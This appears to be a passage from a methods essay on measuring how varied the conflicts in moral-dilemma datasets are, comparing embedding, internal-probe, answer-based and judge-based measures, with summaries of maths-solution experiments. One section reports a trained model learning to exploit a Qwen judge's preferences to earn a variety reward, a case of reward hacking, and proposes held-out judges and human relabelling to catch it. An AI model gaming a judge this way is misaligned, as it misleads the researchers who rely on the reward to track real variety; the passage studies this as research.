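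The score requires a template with slots, such as "[person] is conducting [activity] in a [place] that has recently become a [kind of place]". One version has Armin conducting fieldwork in a country that has become a conflict zone. Another has Jessica conducting market research in a region that has become an economic hotspot. To compare versions i and l:

1. Embed the words in each slot as a vector of length 1, and average the slot vectors of each version. Let η be the direction from one average to the other, which represents the overall change of setting.
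2. For each slot j, compute the change $\Delta_j$ between the two versions, and split it into a part $a_j$ along η and a part $b_j$ at right angles to it:

$$a_j = |\Delta_j \cdot \eta|, \qquad b_j = \lVert \Delta_j - (\Delta_j \cdot \eta)\,\eta \rVert$$

3. Combine the two parts as $g_j = \zeta\,(\lambda a_j + (1-\lambda)\, b_j)$. Here λ is 0.5, which weights the parts equally, and ζ is a scaling factor.
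4. Convert each $g_j$ to a number between 0 and 1 with an S-shaped function, then average over all slots and all pairs of versions.

Susilo and colleagues tested the measure on 218 instances. Each consists of a reference text and two versions of it, one in a distant field and one in a closely related field. A good measure should rate the distant version as more different from the reference. Three of the four variants of the measure were right on all eight instances that the researchers wrote by hand, but so was BERTScore, an existing measure of text similarity. On the 210 instances that language models wrote, the best variant was right 91.9% of the time and ordinary sentence similarity 91.0%, a difference of two instances.

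The researchers put more weight on the size of the gaps between distant and close versions, which on the larger set were up to 5.5 times as large as with sentence similarity. Larger gaps could be useful as a training signal. But the measure's scaling factor and S-shaped function stretch the numbers, so larger gaps don't necessarily mean the measure is more accurate.

The measure works well alongside a count of conflicts. A researcher could first count the conflicts and then measure how varied the settings are within each one. This would accurately describe set A as one conflict in three very different settings.

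It can't replace the count, because it assumes that the conflict is the same. A hundred versions of the nurse's story would score very well. It also needs matching slots. "Its owner has refused permission" and "Her own son would drown" have no matching slots, so it can't compare the conflicts in set B.

Keeping the roles fixed doesn't even guarantee that the conflict stays the same. Fieldwork in a conflict zone raises the question of whether the research is worth the danger to Armin and the people he interviews, while market research in an economic hotspot doesn't. The two sentences have the same grammatical structure, but the words in the last slot change the conflict.

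### Comparing a model's internal vectors

The internal vectors of a language model that writes or answers dilemmas may contain more information about the conflict than a sentence embedding does. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, looked for this information in three small open models from the OLMo family. The study used 300 dilemmas, 20 for each of the 15 pairs of six moral foundations (the five above plus liberty). In one dilemma about care and authority, a nurse breaks protocol to give a dying patient an unapproved painkiller.

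For each pair of foundations, Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe to distinguish the 20 dilemmas from similar sentences without moral content. Each probe's weights define a direction in the model's internal space, and Reblitz-Richardson compared the 15 directions. In the main model, which has about 1.5 billion parameters, the directions for pairs that share a foundation, such as care–fairness and care–loyalty, had an average cosine similarity of 0.27, compared with 0.20 for pairs with no foundation in common. The gap is small but very unlikely to be chance (p = 0.0001), and it was positive in every layer.

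Part of it could still come from the setting. Stories about authority tend to feature bosses, officers and rules, so two sets of dilemmas that share this foundation may also share vocabulary. Comparing each dilemma with a similar neutral sentence should reduce this influence but may not remove it.

Reblitz-Richardson also trained probes on sentences about single foundations. On average, the directions of a dilemma's two foundations accounted for about 12% of the dilemma direction, compared with 4% for foundations not in the dilemma. Reblitz-Richardson interprets the other 88% mainly as structure specific to the conflict, such as the tension between the values, but also finds that writing style probably explains much of it, since the dilemmas are short narratives and the single-foundation sentences are plain statements. A distance based on all of a model's internal information would therefore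 still mix conflict with style.

Simply clustering the internal vectors doesn't work either. When Reblitz-Richardson clustered the vectors of sentences that were each about one moral foundation, the clusters barely matched the foundations. The best match scored 0.03, where 1 is perfect.

A more promising method is to compare only the part of each vector that lies along the six foundation directions. In the study, doing this with the probe directions grouped the dilemmas with the foundations they involve. For set A, the method might well detect loyalty and care. Set B would be harder, because promise-keeping isn't one of the six foundations, and B2 has care on both sides.

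The results also concern pairs of foundations, not individual dilemmas. Each direction summarises many stories, so the study doesn't test whether a model's vectors would separate two dilemmas about care and authority that differ only in whether a patient consented. With about four test dilemmas per pair, the probes' average accuracy of 94% is only a rough estimate.

### Comparing models' answers

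Another approach ignores the text and compares the answers it produces. Suppose M models answer every dilemma several times, and $r_{mi}$ is the share of runs in which model m chooses the life-saving option in dilemma i. The distance between two dilemmas is then the average difference in their answers:

$$d(i,j) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} |r_{mi} - r_{mj}|$$

This distance compares two dilemmas, whereas Zhang and colleagues' disagreement score concerns a single request. The distance requires the options in one dilemma to correspond to those in the other. Matching them is easy in sets A and B, where one option always saves lives, but harder when a dilemma is about whether to eat a friend's cooking.

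The appeal is that the setting matters only if it changes the answers. If models would report the friend about equally often in a hospital and on a trawler, the distance is close to zero, however different the texts are. A single word can also make a large difference if the models respond to it. The following made-up figures give the share of runs in which three models take the boat:

| Dilemma | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Distance from B1 |
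|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1: the owner has refused | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0 |
| B2: her son would drown | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.73 |
| B3: she promised the captain | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| B1, but the owner has agreed | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.03 |

The answers clearly separate the drowning son from the owner's refusal. But they barely separate the refusal from the promise, because different conflicts can easily lead to the same choice, and in both of these cases the models give more weight to the five lives.

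The last row is more worrying because the answers hardly change when the owner agrees, even though the conflict disappears. The models' reasoning may have included the owner's refusal but given it less weight than other considerations, or it may have left the refusal out, and the distance is the same in both cases.

If a decisive detail doesn't affect a model's answers, those answers will hide a real difference between two dilemmas. GPT-4o-mini, for example, gave almost the same rating to the two scenarios about paying off debts described earlier, which people judged very differently. If distance were based on that model's answers, the two scenarios would count as near-duplicates, and a filter would delete one of them, removing the comparison that reveals the model's mistake.

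Using several models helps only if they don't all ignore the same detail. Including people's answers would have solved the problem in the debt example, but people can choose the same option in two different conflicts. Asking for their reasons too would distinguish more of these cases, though someone would have to code the reasons.

Answers can also differ when the conflict is the same, for instance because a model tends to choose whichever option comes first. Researchers can estimate this noise by reordering the options and rewording the dilemma. A difference in answers well above the noise is good evidence that some difference between the dilemmas affects the models' answers. Similar answers are much weaker evidence that the conflicts are the same, so they shouldn't be a reason to delete a dilemma.

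## How can a measure of conflict variety be tested?

Conflict codes, summaries, retrained encoders and models' answers can all be used to measure the distance between two dilemmas, and each can fail differently. Sets A and B can show that a measure fails, but they contain only six short texts, so passing is weak evidence that it works. EmbDivBench, the benchmark by Su and colleagues, is much larger, but its categories are Wikipedia topics rather than moral conflicts. A proper test needs many dilemmas in which the setting and the conflict vary independently.

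### Crossing setting and conflict

Two dilemmas can share a setting, a conflict, both or neither. The table gives an example of each case with its cosine distance. The distance of 0.05 for a reworded text is a new assumption, and the other distances follow from the similarities assumed earlier.

| | Same conflict | Different conflict |
|---|---|---|
| **Same setting** | B1 and a rewording of B1: 0.05 | B1 and B2: 0.10 |
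| **Different setting** | A1 and A2: 0.80 | A1 and B2: 0.90 |

Almost any score will place the reworded text closest and the unrelated dilemmas furthest apart, so those two cells reveal little. The other two separate a measure of conflict from a measure of topic. A valid measure d has to satisfy

$$d(\text{new setting, same conflict}) < d(\text{same setting, new conflict})$$

The embedding distances fail the test because changing only the setting gives a distance of 0.80, while changing only the conflict gives 0.10. In the table, a new conflict adds 0.05 to the distance when the setting stays the same and 0.10 when it changes, for an average of 0.075. A new setting adds 0.775 on average, which is 0.70 more and equals the gap between 0.80 and 0.10. A measure therefore passes only if a new conflict changes the distance more than a new setting does.

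Passing this test is a minimum requirement. Ideally, a measure for counting conflicts should ignore the setting completely, so that A1 and A2 are about as close as B1 and its rewording. Researchers also have to decide beforehand what counts as a new conflict. For example, they should not expect a measure to treat reducing the number of strangers Ana could rescue from five to four as a bigger change than moving the story from a hospital to a trawler.

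### Writing and labelling the pairs

A simple way to get enough pairs is to write the same ten conflicts in each of ten settings. The resulting 100 texts contain 450 pairs with the same conflict in different settings and 450 pairs with different conflicts in the same setting.

The writers have to watch for settings that change the conflict. The hospital setting does this by giving the nurse a professional duty, and making her a hospital visitor would avoid it. The writers should also avoid naming the values, because if every text about loyalty contains the word "loyal", a simple word count will pass the test.

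The encoder under test should not be used to choose the pairs, because that would partly determine the result, as it did in the proverb test by Sourati and colleagues. Researchers who train an encoder should also keep some conflicts and settings out of its training data, since it could otherwise pass the test by memorising them.

Small edits need a separate comparison. Changing "Ana" to "Eva" in B1 does not affect the conflict, while changing "refused" to "granted" removes it. Each edit replaces one word, so a measure that changes only with the second edit must depend on more than the amount of changed text.

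At least two people should independently label whether each pair of texts poses the same conflict, because the writer's intention isn't enough to establish this. They shouldn't know what the writer intended or how any measure scored the pair. The pairs should come in random order, because someone who reads ten flood stories in a row will soon notice what the writer keeps changing. The instructions should specify what to compare, such as which value each option sacrifices and whether anyone has consented. Labellers also need a way to report that a text contains no conflict.

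Comparing two dilemmas may be easier than coding their values. A coder who has to name both values in a dilemma can hesitate between "care" and "compassion", but someone comparing two dilemmas only has to decide whether the same thing is at stake in both. Researchers should still report the disputed pairs separately, because when people disagree about whether two conflicts are the same, a measure that matches either judgment isn't clearly wrong.

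When the measure being tested is based on conflict codes, one group of people should write the codes and another should label the pairs, so that the codes and labels don't share blind spots.

### Counting correct rankings

Researchers usually score whole sets, so the test should also compare sets. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, use a simple statistic called *concordance*. They take two sets of equal size, one of which is known to be more varied, and check whether a score D ranks it higher. Over N such comparisons, the concordance is

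$$C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{b=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\bigl[D(S_{\text{high}}^{(b)}) > D(S_{\text{low}}^{(b)})\bigr]$$

where the term in the sum is 1 if the score ranks the more varied set higher and 0 otherwise. Guessing gives 50%.

The six texts in sets A and B can form 15 pairs. The three pairs within set A each contain one conflict and the other 12 each contain two, which gives 3 × 12 = 36 comparisons between a one-conflict pair and a two-conflict pair. The pairs within set A have a distance of 0.8. Nine of the two-conflict pairs combine a text from set A with one from set B, at a distance of 0.9, so the mean distance ranks them correctly in all 9 × 3 = 27 comparisons. The other three are within set B, at a distance of 0.1, so the mean distance ranks them incorrectly in all 3 × 3 = 9 comparisons. Its concordance is 27/36, or 75%.

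That looks respectable, but the score failed every comparison in which the set with more conflicts had fewer settings, a concordance of 0%. Researchers should therefore report concordance for these crossed comparisons separately.

The formula counts a tie as an error, which penalises coarse codes because they produce many ties. Giving a tie half a point is fairer. The comparisons also reuse the same texts, and 36 comparisons among six texts are much weaker evidence than 36 comparisons that each use new texts. The margin of error should therefore depend on how many conflicts and settings the test contains.

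### A test on maths solutions

Lee and colleagues ran the closest existing experiment, which used solutions to maths problems. They tested whether the usual scores detect different approaches, meaning different strategies for reaching the same correct answer. Two solutions count as different approaches if they use different mathematical tools, set the problem up differently or view it differently, for example with coordinates instead of pure geometry.

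The researchers chose 80 pairs of model-written solutions to 20 problems. For each problem, they had labelled two pairs as using the same approach and two as using different approaches. Seventeen annotators with engineering-related degrees then judged the pairs without seeing those labels. Each pair received two independent judgements, which agreed 80% of the time, and the researchers resolved the disagreements. If the annotators used both answers about equally often, 80% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.6, similar to the 0.58 for labelling the main value in Russian texts.

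Bigram distance and embedding distance both overstated some differences and understated others. In one example, two solutions used the same property of quadratic equations but did the algebra differently, while a third used another method with similar notation. Both measures gave a larger distance between the two solutions that shared a method than between solutions that used different methods.

Lee and colleagues trace the errors to two causes. The first is *scaffolding*, material that most correct solutions to a problem share, such as the restated conditions and the answer format. They measured how widely each solution's words occur in the other correct solutions to the same problem, and the median was 61.2%. On problems above the median, both scores were much worse at distinguishing approaches. The flood sentence has the same effect in set B, where it makes up 72% of each text.

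The second cause is paraphrase. Rewriting details, such as changing y = mx + b to mx − y + b = 0, pushed same-approach pairs further apart than different-approach pairs. The comparison is somewhat biased against the scores because the researchers rewrote only the same-approach pairs, and rewriting the others would probably have increased their distances too. It still shows that changing the notation can affect a score as much as changing the method.

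### Using a model as the judge

Lee and colleagues needed many more labels to test whole sets, so they had GPT-5.2 sort correct solutions into groups by approach. Its groupings matched the human reference labels on 85% of the 80 pairs, and on all but two of the 64 pairs where the two annotators had agreed.

GPT-5.2 therefore matched the researchers' decision on only 6 of the 16 disputed pairs, which is no better than guessing. Claude Sonnet 5 also agreed with 85% of the labels overall, but it made different errors. It matched the labels on 57 of the 64 clear pairs and therefore on 11 of the 16 disputed ones. There are too few disputed pairs to say which model handles them better, but the paper's main conclusions held with either model as judge.

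The researchers also found that a simple prompt made the judge split solutions too readily, treating new notation as a new approach. In their final prompt, they listed differences to ignore and told the judge to merge groups when in doubt. A model that counts conflicts would need a similar list that includes occupations and places.

### One approach against two, and two against three

The main test compared sets of four solutions to the same problem. The easiest comparison was between a set with one approach and a set with two. The harder ones were two approaches against three and three against four. Lee and colleagues tested n-gram distance, Self-BLEU, embedding distance and two scores designed for maths, one that counts distinct equations and another that splits solutions into steps and compares the steps' embeddings.

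All of them did fairly well when comparing one approach with two, but their concordance fell substantially on both harder comparisons. Lee and colleagues plot these values but don't give the exact numbers. The pattern was the same for solutions from three different models, with other encoders, with sets of six, and on a harder collection of problems.

Part of this fall is arithmetic. Four solutions form six pairs. If all four use the same approach, no pairs differ in approach. Four pairs differ with two approaches, five with three, and six with four. The easiest comparison, one approach against two, therefore changes four pairs, while each of the harder ones changes only one.

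Suppose different-approach pairs are on average one standard deviation further apart than same-approach pairs, and the random variation in each pair's distance is independent. Mean distance would then have a concordance of 88% when comparing one approach with two, but only 61% when comparing two with three or three with four. A noisy score can therefore do worse on finer comparisons even if it distinguishes individual pairs equally well.

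This only partly explains the scores' poor results. The distances themselves are also at fault, because a measure that separated the pairs cleanly would pass all three comparisons. Lee and colleagues also tested individual pairs, without averaging over a set. Embedding distance was the weakest score for all three models' solutions, and n-gram distance was the best for two of them.

The labels also predicted how often a majority vote was right. Lee and colleagues had a small Llama model write 16 solutions per problem and took the most common answer. That answer was right 45.0% of the time when all 16 solutions used one approach and 57.4% when they covered four. Dilemma researchers could run a similar check by using each measure to choose a small subset of a large set of dilemmas, then testing which subset best predicts a model's choices on the rest. A subset that covers more conflicts should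 predict better, provided the model's choices depend on the conflict.

### What happens when variety is rewarded

An earlier example suggested that a generator rewarded for dispersion could earn most of the reward by changing the setting. Lee and colleagues tested the equivalent for maths by training models to solve problems, with and without an extra reward for variety. They then estimated the average number of approaches among 16 correct solutions to a problem. The figures for the three-billion-parameter (3B) model are averages over three training runs.

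| Reward | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.30 | 1.96 |
| Correct answers only | 1.71 | 1.76 |
| Plus embedding variety | 1.69 | 1.51 |
| Plus variety of wording | 1.61 | 1.52 |
| Plus variety of equations | 1.75 | 1.57 |

Every kind of training reduced the number of approaches, and the extra rewards didn't reliably prevent this. For the 3B model, the differences between rewards were within run-to-run variation. For the 7B model, all three variety rewards gave fewer approaches than rewarding correct answers alone. One result favoured an embedding reward. After training for twice as long, the 3B model kept 1.59 approaches with that reward and 1.45 without it, though the longer training barely improved accuracy further.

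To see how a score for wording could rise while approaches became fewer, Lee and colleagues split the average distance into two parts. If α is the share of pairs with the same approach, then

$$\text{mean distance} = \alpha\,\mu_{\text{same}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mu_{\text{different}}$$

where the two μ terms are the average distances within each kind of pair. During the part of training in which the wording score rose, 80.6% of the increase came from greater distances between solutions with the same approach. The model was learning to write the same method in more ways.

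Anyone who has labelled a dilemma set can do the same calculation. In sets A and B together, 3 of the 15 pairs share a conflict, and their average distance is 0.80. The other 12 pairs have an average distance of 0.70. The weighted average is 0.2 × 0.80 + 0.8 × 0.70 = 0.72, the mean distance calculated earlier for all six texts. Texts with the same conflict are therefore further apart on average than texts with different conflicts, which the overall mean does not show.

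### Rewarding the judge's count

If surface scores make poor rewards, a natural alternative is to reward the variety that a model judge finds. Lee and colleagues tried this with an open Qwen model as the judge. It grouped the correct solutions by approach, and each solution in a group of size |C| earned an extra reward of

$$r = \frac{1}{\sqrt{|C|}}$$

When the judge puts eight solutions in one group, each solution earns 0.35, and when it sorts them into two groups of four, each earns 0.50. The model being trained gets the higher reward even when the judge has split a single approach in two.

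GPT-5.2 counted an average of 1.43 approaches in the model's solutions after training, compared with 1.79 when training rewarded only correct answers. It had counted more approaches than the Qwen judge before training, but counted fewer afterwards. A constant difference in strictness between the judges can't explain this reversal, and Lee and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to exploit the Qwen judge's preferences.

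The Qwen judge was cheaper than the model whose labels the researchers had mainly checked against people's, so a better judge might have stayed accurate for longer. But even a good judge is known to be accurate only on the kind of text it was tested on, and training the generator changes that text. A dilemma generator might learn to mention a promise in passing, so that the judge records a new conflict even though the choice doesn't depend on the promise. To catch this, researchers should keep a second judge out of training and have people label a fresh sample of dilemmas after training.

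### When embeddings get the order right

Surface scores can still be useful for comparing very different sets. Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, collected ideas for fitness products from 99 people and from GPT-4o under several prompts, with ten ideas per person or simulated person. A language model labelled each idea by kind of fitness, psychological need and product form. The researchers counted distinct combinations of labels, much as one would count conflict codes.

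They also applied two embedding measures. The first links ideas whose cosine similarity is above 0.80, then divides the number of separate groups by the number of ideas. The second measures how far each idea lies from the average of the others. A *persona* in the table is a short description of a person whose perspective the model should take.

| Source of ideas | Label combinations | Separate groups | Distance from average |
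|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 89 | 47.8% | 6.9 |
| Draft, then revise for variety | 162 | 78.0% | 9.3 |
| Personas of fitness entrepreneurs | 164 | 84.5% | 7.6 |
| Personas of ordinary people | 208 | 97.9% | 8.5 |
| Ordinary personas, then revise | 264 | 100.0% | 10.1 |
| People | 208 | 98.8% | 11.6 |

The first embedding measure ranks the five prompts in the same order as the labels do. The second ranks the same prompts as least and most varied but orders the others differently. It also leads to a different conclusion on one of the study's main questions, whether a language model can produce more varied ideas than people. The best prompt scores higher than people on label combinations but well below them on distance from the average.

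The size of the gap between people and the plain prompt also depended on the measure. Deng and colleagues divided each gap by the spread of scores across repeated samples. The three label-based measures gave gaps of 5.0 to 6.8. The first embedding measure gave a slightly smaller gap of 4.6, and the second gave a gap of 16.4, two to three times as large as the label-based ones. The labels are imperfect too, since two labelling models had a kappa of 0.70, so none of these figures is the true gap.

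Embeddings could reproduce the broad order even though they were wrong about individual pairs. Two people's suggestions to eat more fruit had a cosine similarity of only 0.37, while a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope had 0.71. Such errors matter less when a whole set is repetitive in every respect. The plain prompt kept producing the same kinds of product for the same needs, so both labels and embeddings showed little variety. A dilemma generator that keeps writing about the same nurse with the same problem would also, correctly, get a low dispersion score.

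### Similar embeddings, different content

GPT-4o's ideas all answered the same request, so they shared a topic. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined whether a shared prompt makes answers look more alike than they are. Three annotators rated each of 90 pairs of answers to open-ended questions, first for overall similarity, then separately for meaning and form.

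In one pair with a cosine similarity of 0.852, the answers gave different definitions and had different structures. Annotators rated the pair 3 out of 5 for similarity of meaning and 2 out of 5 for overall similarity. Across all 90 pairs, embedding similarity had a correlation of 0.417 with the ratings of meaning. Matching the answers sentence by sentence with the same encoder raised the correlation to 0.606, and even BLEU reached 0.538.

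The study concerns chatbot answers in general, and 90 pairs are too few to compare the measures precisely. But the advantage of sentence matching suggests an easy improvement for dilemmas like those in set B, which differ in only one sentence. It wouldn't help with set A, where the nurse's story and the deckhand's have no matching sentences.

The choice of measure also changed how similar 18 language models appeared to be. Qiu and colleagues used a scale on which 1 means two models' answers are as similar as two answers from the same model, and 0 means they are no more similar than random answers to random questions. The models scored 0.905 by embedding similarity and 0.341 by BLEU.

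### From maths problems to dilemmas

None of these three experiments used labelled moral conflicts. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues used dilemmas in their comparison, but they counted value concepts, not conflicts.

The n-gram results for sets A and B come from counting words, and the effect of duplicates on a mean distance follows from its formula, so these two arguments against surface scores don't rely on analogy with other kinds of text. But the cosines for the two sets are assumed, and the claim that embeddings would fail a crossed test on realistic dilemmas relies on evidence from stories, edited sentences and maths.

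The maths experiment matches set B more closely than set A. Its solutions all answer the same problem, so they share much of their text, and the researchers never applied an approach to a new problem. The closest they came to changing the setting was paraphrasing, which usually changes less than a new setting does. If rewriting an equation can outweigh a change of method, moving a story from a hospital to a trawler should be able to outweigh a change of conflict, but that is an inference.

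People may also agree less often about conflicts than the annotators did about maths. The annotators had relevant training and a definition with three clear criteria, and no moral theory gave them a reason to classify the solutions differently, whereas one might for B1 and B3.

The analogy with maths is most tentative for the training results. A maths model has to reach the right answer, which limits how much it can vary its solutions. A dilemma generator can use any setting, so it has more ways to earn a dispersion reward without changing the conflict. But it can also produce new conflicts more easily than a small model can find another way to solve a geometry problem. Only a training run with labelled dilemmas would show whether it learns to vary the settings or the conflicts.
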